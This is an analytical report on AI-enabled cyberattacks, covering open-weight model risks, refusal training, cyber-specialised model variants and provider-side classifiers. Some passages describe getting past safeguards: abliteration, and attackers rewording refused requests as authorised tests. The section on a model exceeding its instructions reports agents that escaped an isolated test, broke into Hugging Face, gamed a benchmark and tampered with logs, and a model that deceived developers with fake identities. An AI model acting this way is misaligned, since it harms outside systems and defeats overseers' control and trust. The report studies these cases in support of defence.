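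One family of models has improved quickly. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Some tests may overstate what GLM-5.3 could do with unfamiliar software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Researchers found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of its successful runs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, but a real undiscovered flaw has no clean version to compare it with. Irregular has seen hosted models use remembered code too, so it's hard to say whether memorisation makes the measured lag too short or too long.

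AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model could match them by about the middle of 2027. This is an extrapolation from a handful of models, and the wait could be longer if developers keep their most capable weights private, as DeepSeek may do.

### The events of "Black October"

The name "Black October" spread online during a run of security news in October 2026. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a Reddit discussion with more than 1,300 upvotes in which one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cyber security. The incidents discussed included vulnerabilities in the widely used software development tools PHP, GitLab and Node.js, and breaches involving cloud infrastructure, software updates and digital certificates.

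The best-known item was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that had been in PHP for about ten years. By one estimate, 70% of websites run on PHP. Lake (2026) reported in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models. On 21 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had not yet seen anyone exploit them. Five days later it added them to its catalogue of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

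Other incidents fit the name "Black October" less well. Attackers altered files on the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, between April and July, months before the label was applied to the attack. Lake's account of the month also includes a Claude agent that tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project during an AISI test in July. In another case, a hacker used ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's security). The label therefore covers newly found flaws, old break-ins that had just come to light, AI agents acting without permission and people attacking with AI.

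The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of whether attacks rose. As the Daily Dot notes, a growing number means that people are finding and reporting more of them, but successful attacks may not have grown at the same rate. The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen by late November is better evidence, though it could partly reflect criminals using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Teruel expected something like this in July, when he told Axios that hackers would probably spend the next few months making existing operations cheaper and faster instead of trying new techniques.

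### Whether open models caused the attacks

The Daily Dot's account doesn't link any of the October incidents to an open-weight model. The AOMEI compromise ran from April to July, so GLM-5.3, whose weights were released at the end of August, can't have caused it. The NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs partly to open models but did not separate their effect from that of illegal API resellers.

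The attackers in one ransomware operation left a directory of their files exposed on the internet, giving a rare view of how criminals use AI. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, targeted an estimated 62 organisations. The files recorded 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. A person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while AI agents carried out the intrusion. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request as an authorised security test.

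The attackers used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, including open-weight ones. The models they used may therefore have been open-weight or closed. Either way, they were using a hosted service, where somebody could have screened the requests or closed the account. AI only partly explains their success. SOCRadar, the security firm that analysed the files, identified reused passwords as the main reason the attackers could do so much damage. In one case, a single password opened the victim's remote access, servers and backups.

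Published evidence of misuse will tend to understate the role of open models. The provider of a hosted model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, but a criminal who runs a private copy leaves no records with any provider. Investigators learn about that use only if they seize a machine or the criminal makes a mistake.

Researchers can at least test what an attacker could do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an October experiment in which Epoch AI simulated an unsophisticated hacker using GLM-5.3 against web browsers. The experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published in a program's code and when it reaches users' computers. The team gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours per version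 in an offline environment.

GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

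The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished vulnerability. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues made no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders. They expected the threat to grow, and noted that Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might be stronger at this kind of work, in early November.

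### Whether defenders gained as much

Defenders have used the same models to find many software flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium severity or higher, and some were about 40 years old. GLM-5.2 was already useful for defensive work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it performed about as well as leading US models when the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep tested it on investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. It cost roughly half as much to run.

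These figures measure discovery, but a flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI was making old vulnerabilities cheaper to find and exploit, while defenders had not sped up. Developers have to test a patch and get everyone to deploy it. Yang thinks the imbalance could be temporary, because AI might eventually apply patches automatically without interrupting normal operations.

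The gains also differ between defenders. An approved organisation can use a hosted model that is several months ahead, so open weights mainly offer it privacy, stability and lower costs. A small company that no provider has approved gains much more, as does a criminal, who would struggle to get approval. Open release therefore probably helps attackers more than it helps the best-connected defenders, who maintain much of the software everyone else uses. How it affects smaller defenders depends on whether they have the time and skill to use the model before somebody attacks them.

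Nobody has measured the benefits to defenders and the harm from attacks on a common scale. Counting the vulnerabilities found and the break-ins that occurred doesn't show how many break-ins were prevented or how many would have happened without AI.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Shortly before the October incidents, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. In his view, cyberattacks would have accelerated, without a sudden move to a new level of risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same threshold of ability. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

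The argument drew steady criticism, which Lambert (2026) answered on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Some critics had told him that the leading AI laboratories and safety researchers never predicted a true disaster, and he replied with examples from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert thought was a more reasonable description.

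Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was "nervous about it". He conceded that he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. For anyone who hadn't expected one, he wrote, "fine" understated the coming change in how the industry works with software, which would be expensive. He also used Epoch's experiment to explain why an exploit doesn't automatically lead to harm. A criminal with the Firefox attack would still have to set up a web page and get people to visit it.

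GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of his claim about Mythos. Between April and August, selected defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That software was therefore probably somewhat safer when criminals downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August than it had been in April. If Mythos had leaked on the day Anthropic announced it, attackers and defenders would have started using it at the same time.

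A month was also too short to wait for evidence. The AOMEI compromise lasted from April to July and was still news in October, and attackers who used GLM-5.3 in September could stay hidden just as long. But the NCSC's report in late November fits Lambert's description fairly well, since roughly three months after the release the agency saw many more AI-assisted attacks but no new kinds of weakness.

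If an open release caused a steady increase in ordinary ransomware, and the damage outweighed the benefit to defenders, that would be reason enough to keep the next model hosted. The case for withholding weights therefore doesn't depend on the prediction Lambert wants to hold his opponents to, that open models will cripple cyber infrastructure and cause harm on an unprecedented scale.

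## Controls built into the model

A developer can also change the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests, trying to keep it from acquiring a dangerous ability, or making separate versions for different users. These are the only safeguards that stay with the weights after publication, and their value then depends on how hard they are to undo.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training usually comes late in development, when the model already has most of its skills. The developer collects requests the model should decline and similar ones it should answer, then trains it on good responses to both. Reinforcement learning often follows, with a person or another model grading the answers. The developer then looks for jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusals, and trains the model to resist them. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes retesting the model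 against old jailbreaks and using automated attackers to search for new ones.

A model trained to refuse to write exploits can usually still explain, review and repair code, so it loses little general ability. But it becomes less useful to people whose legitimate work looks like an attack, such as penetration testers.

Refusal training rarely survives once somebody else holds the weights, because the model still has the underlying capability and they only have to remove its tendency to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals.

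Some methods of removing a model's refusals need no further training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and otherwise worked much as before. Companies now sell access to "abliterated" models, which rely on this kind of edit.

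### Reducing the ability itself

Data filtering is one way to try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. Before training, the developer uses classifiers to find and remove documents about the subject. If the model never learns the skill, an attacker would have to teach it, which should take more work than removing a refusal.

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

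The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it removed many harmless documents. A developer may not find out that a filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, and would then have to train the model again. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could make up for some of what the models lacked.

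In unlearning, a developer tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired by training it to do badly on a chosen subject while preserving its performance on others. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch on filtered data, but the knowledge tends to be easy to restore. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues tested leading unlearning methods on hazardous biology and undid them within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The gap between 16 steps for unlearning and 10,000 for filtering is large enough to suggest that developers do better to keep knowledge out than to try to remove it, though the comparison is inexact because the two teams used different models and attacks.

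A developer can't tell from either result how well the methods would work for hacking. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question because offensive and defensive security skills are so closely linked. A filter for biological threats can target a fairly distinct body of literature, but one for cyberattacks would have to deal with bug reports, patches and secure programming manuals, all of which explain how software fails. Even if the developer removed every published exploit, a strong model, like a strong programmer, might work out how to write one from an understanding of memory and networks. Filtering out the material that teaches those subjects would make the model worse at ordinary programming.

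Anthropic tried to weaken Claude Opus 4.7 at cyber tasks. It said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", according to ITPro, and it released the model shortly after giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The personal blog jcmunera reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

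The blog calls the gap between the two Claude models intentional, but Opus 4.7 was the weaker model overall and would probably have scored lower anyway. A more informative comparison is with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new model better overall but about the same on cyber tasks. That is what one would expect if the experiment had limited its hacking skills, although only a second copy trained without the experiment could confirm it. Opus 4.7 still beat GPT-5.4, so any reduction was modest.

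### Why the text of a request is not enough

A refusal rule works well when almost nobody has a good reason to make the request or when its wording reveals its purpose. In security work, however, the same action is often legal or criminal depending on who owns the target.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a complete tool that gets past the Mac's built-in password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A security team might use the tool to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, and a thief might use it to take over people's accounts. OpenAI's general model refused the request, but a version for approved security researchers answered it.

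Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a certain request are attackers. Helping an attacker does harm *H* on average, and helping a defender brings a benefit *B*. The model should then decline if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If helping an attacker does 50 times as much harm as helping a defender does good, the model should decline a request when more than about 2% of the people sending it are attackers. At 3%, it should decline even though it will turn away 97 defenders for every 3 attackers. If the provider can identify a group of users in which only one in 1,000 is an attacker, the model should answer them. Nobody knows the real share of attackers (*p*) or the real harm (*H*), and the harm differs greatly between requests.

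Axios reported in April 2026, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, that OpenAI was putting less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI has also combined the two approaches in one model, training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

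### OpenAI's cyber variants

OpenAI also makes separate models for approved defenders by further training a general model. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four in 2026, came out in April. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes two changes from the standard GPT-5.4. The variant declines fewer legitimate security requests, and it can reverse-engineer compiled programs, so analysts can look for malware or vulnerabilities without the source code.

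OpenAI at first stressed that the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was no more capable than GPT-5.5, only less restrictive on security topics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. When asked for a working exploit for a known vulnerability, the public model refused, GPT-5.5 with relaxed filters wrote and documented one, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also ran the attack against a test server and took control of it. OpenAI said it would still block attempts to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

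In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to make it "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). After that, approved users got a more skilled model as well as fewer refusals.

The clearest measurements concern GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released in August and based on GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time. OpenAI counted how often each model responded to requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

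| Model and conditions | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the service's filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters lifted for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Lifting the filters made almost no difference, because Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. Approved researchers who needed this kind of help had to use a different model. OpenAI chose requests from the most sensitive end of the range, so the result doesn't show that the filters are unimportant for ordinary defensive work. The test also measured whether a model responded, not whether its answer was correct. GPT-5.5-Cyber's result of 57.3% is consistent with complaints from security researchers that the model, which OpenAI had made for them, kept refusing their requests.

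GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training had mixed effects on its skill. It beat the general model, Sol, at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on the ExploitGym test, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse than Sol on a test that also graded vulnerability reports. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports, so a defender who mainly needs clear reports may be better off with Sol. Sol also did better at building full exploits for Chrome's V8 when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600.

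The variant was useful on real software. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could have combined, three critical flaws in a popular database, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a widely used operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges. Google has fixed the V8 flaw that OpenAI describes in detail.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, followed on 5 November. OpenAI rates both models "Critical". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that an early search of Firefox with the new variant found 81 unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI says the variant beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, the security firm that also tested GLM-5.3, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets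 in OpenAI's own challenges. If Irregular is right, the variant gives approved users less additional raw skill than its name suggests.

Separate variants are expensive to maintain, because each new general model needs another round of training and testing. They also work as an access control only while OpenAI hosts them. A thief who stole a cyber variant's weights would have a model that already complies with most requests, while one who stole the standard model would first have to remove its refusals, which would not stop a capable group for long.

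### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, but they differ in the service around it. When classifiers detect that a Fable request is related to cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic has lifted the cyber safeguards for the defenders who use Mythos.

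The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions never trigger a switch, and in those sessions the model performs effectively as well as Mythos. Public users therefore lose little outside the restricted subjects, and Anthropic can restrict a few uses without weakening the model for everyone. It could also run one assessment of the underlying model's tendency to misbehave and apply the result to both products.

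The arrangement relies heavily on controls outside the model. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model, so the weights behind Fable contain them too. Someone who stole those weights would only have to remove the model's own refusals to use these abilities. Fable and Mythos are therefore an example of control over use, even though they look like two variants of a model. Opus 4.7 is the clearer case of Anthropic trying to change what a model can do.

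### A model that exceeds its instructions

Controls on users address danger that comes from the person making the request. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the models isolated from the internet.

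According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. They found a flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet, where they found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face and other services. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. It attributes much of the activity to the research model, which it had never intended to release.

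The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's first public account described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the models' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

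Verifying the user would not have helped, because the user was OpenAI. Ordinary refusal training is also poorly suited to this problem, because the original request was legitimate and the harm came from steps the agents chose later. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public services would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Staff also missed an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network, but the responders decided they didn't need to stop the test.

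The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious case, but AISI saw similar behaviour in a test that began on 25 July. AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits. GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them, according to OpenAI, and models from another laboratory caused the rest.

### Training a model to stay within scope

OpenAI's response included training GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that looks for exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". To test this, OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the July incident. The test gives the model a difficult task alongside supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Any attack on those services counts as a violation.

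Riley reports that in a test designed to elicit violations, GPT-6 Cyber broke the rules in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a roughly eightyfold improvement. OpenAI saw no violations when it added the instructions.

Even a low rate can matter when a company runs many agents. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.07% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9993¹²⁰⁰, or about 57%. At the older model's rate, the expected number of violators would be about 66. The agents in July were not independent, since one could pass a discovery to the others, so a single violation could have had much wider effects.

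Results from GPT-6 Astra are a reason not to rely too heavily on one test. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Astra created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers. AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour, and it simulated every action, so nobody was harmed.

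The two tests gave Astra different opportunities to break the rules, and it could pass one while failing the other. Similarly, GPT-6 Cyber's honeypot result shows that OpenAI has made one known failure much rarer, but it is weaker evidence about failures the company didn't anticipate. OpenAI had already advised users of its earlier cyber models to work in isolated environments, specify which systems the model may access and review its riskier actions.

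Scope training protects outsiders from an honest user's agent. It does little against a dishonest user, who can list a victim's servers as authorised targets. Someone with the weights could probably also train it away as easily as a refusal. But an honest user has no reason to remove it, because she doesn't want her agent to attack outsiders. Scope training could therefore remain useful in a model with published weights, whereas refusals in such a model mostly inconvenience users who don't remove them.

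## Screening requests at the provider

The classifiers that screen requests to a hosted model are separate from the model, so the provider can update them without retraining it and set them differently for different customers. The classifiers have to work within seconds, and nearly all the people whose requests they screen are doing legitimate work.

### What the classifiers look for

After restoring public access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort security requests.

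| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a machine, hunting for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | Block it, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
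| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow it |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but bans them because attackers gain much more from them. High-risk work is legitimate only with permission, which a classifier can't confirm from the text. Reverse-engineering malware counts as benign and debugging it is prohibited, but a malware analyst may need to do both to get a single sample to run.

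Requests to find vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. As competitors' models improve, the boundary between the categories moves, much like DeepSeek's release tiers, so Anthropic should permit more of this work.

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. The margin helps protect against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifiers may only unlock something harmless.

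OpenAI sets a similar limit. For users outside its trusted access programme, its monitors block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits, in addition to whatever the model itself refuses.

### From the prompt to the account

Suppose the engineer who found a crash in her employer's server software uses an ordinary account to ask GPT-6 Astra whether the crash is exploitable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner compares the response with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the response if it falls into a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in Astra's internal activity as it writes. If these patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the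 output until a separate check determines whether to continue.

A user whose request is screened may notice only a delay. According to OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, users may see a message about additional safety checks, followed by either the answer or a notice that the service can't show it. They can also retry with a weaker model. If many recent requests from an account looked risky, these checks can temporarily apply to all its requests, including those unrelated to security.

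On Fable, the service tells the user when it blocks a request and falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. A mistaken block does less harm this way, since the engineer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company similarly rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 in early 2026.

A provider also has to decide whether to tell users that it has intervened. In June, Anthropic apologised for hiding a different set of Fable safeguards, which concerned AI development rather than cyber security (Fortune, 2026). It made them visible but warned developers that this would make them easier to work around. It also expected more false positives while it improved the classifiers, according to the notice reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

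The provider can examine a response again after sending it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns weapons, points out that offline classifiers can be more accurate than real-time ones because no user is waiting for a response. Offline classifiers can't withdraw an answer, but they can reveal a new jailbreak or an account that needs attention.

OpenAI may then add monitoring, impose stricter blocks, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. On the API, a business may lose access to the model for up to a week unless it appeals successfully. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation can lose access because of one user's behaviour if it hasn't given each user a separate identifier. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

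### Why most blocks fall on legitimate users

If attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. To use invented figures, suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security-related requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would then block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones.

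- Of the 1,000 malicious requests, the classifier catches 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 legitimate requests, it blocks 19,980.
- It therefore blocks 20,930 requests in total, and about 95% of those blocks fall on legitimate users.

More generally, let *m* be the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. The share of blocks that fall on legitimate users is then:

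(1 − *m*)*f* / [*mt* + (1 − *m*)*f*]

Catching every malicious request would barely change the result, because so few requests are malicious. Halving the false-block rate to 1% would let through almost 10,000 more legitimate requests, but about 91% of blocks would still be mistakes.

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which it blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and also blocks more legitimate work:

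| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.2%) | 800 | 200 | 1,998 | 71% |
| Middle (95% and 2%) | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 95% |
| Strict (99% and 10%) | 990 | 10 | 99,900 | 99% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 150 more malicious requests but adds 17,982 false blocks, or about 120 for each extra malicious request stopped. Moving from the middle to the strict setting stops only 40 more and adds about 2,000 false blocks for each. If harm outweighs benefit by 50 to 1, as in the earlier example, neither move is worthwhile. The middle setting can still look acceptable because its average of 21 false blocks per malicious request caught includes the easy cases that the lenient setting would catch anyway. A provider with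 a good fallback model can be stricter, because a wrongly blocked defender still gets the fallback model's answer and loses only the difference between the two answers.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. Suppose the provider sends the 20,930 flagged requests to another classifier with the same 95% and 2% rates, and blocks only those that both flag. It would catch about 903 of the 1,000 malicious requests and wrongly block about 400 legitimate ones. The real improvement would be smaller, since the two classifiers would often misclassify the same requests. But the calculation shows why both companies use a first check that takes little compute to select requests for a more careful one.

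Small error rates also add up over many requests. If each security-related request has an independent 2% risk of being wrongly blocked, an engineer who sends 50 a week has a 64% chance of at least one false block that week (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An attacker with a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt has the same 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The classifier will have stopped about 19 of those attempts, which is a good reason to investigate the account. But the engineer will also have about 20 blocks after 1,000 requests, so the proportion of requests blocked distinguishes the two much better than the number of blocks. OpenAI's account-level checks respond to a high volume of risky-looking requests, which could count against a busy defender.

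### What the providers have measured

The most detailed published tests of these classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's best-known result is that its classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That test used an early 2025 system guarding an older Claude model, and automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons, so it doesn't measure how well Anthropic stops cyberattacks today.

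In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read responses, using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Across 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Attackers could exploit the classifiers because each one checked only half of the exchange. They scattered a question through harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks each response together with its prompt. The rate of serious bypasses fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 test queries to 2 in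 226,000, but screening cost 50% more.

They then split the screening into two stages to reduce the computing it needed. The first stage is a probe, a small detector that reuses calculations the model has already made while writing. Only the exchanges it flags go to a second check, which uses more computing and combines a probe with a separate classifier. The final version needed less than one-fortieth as much computing as the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

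Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore be using a less capable model, though someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

Low false-block rates are easier to achieve when a classifier has a narrow target. When Anthropic extended its protections to dual-use biology for Fable 5, it at first blocked almost all biology queries and accepted many false positives. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for one profession. If 1% of conversations concerned security and all the false blocks fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of security conversations were wrongly blocked. Tech Jacks Solutions similarly argues that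 the low intervention rate Anthropic reports for Fable's classifiers offers little reassurance to people who mainly ask the kinds of questions that trigger them.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with default safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to show that a flaw is real. With the safeguards relaxed for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The results reflect both screening and the model's own refusals, but they show that an unapproved defender will rarely get this kind of help. Better classifiers wouldn't change that, because OpenAI has chosen to reserve most of this work for people it has verified.

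Tests of resistance to cyber jailbreaks have had mixed results. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that, with six hours of expert effort, AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query it tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For Astra, OpenAI's automated searches found further jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that unlocked prohibited behaviour while leaving the model's skills sufficiently intact.

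Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable after the bypass that the US government cited in June. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on what the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score 0 now that every scanner detects it. The scale measures failure better than a count of bypasses does, although someone still has to judge what attackers could already do.

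### Legitimate work since April 2026

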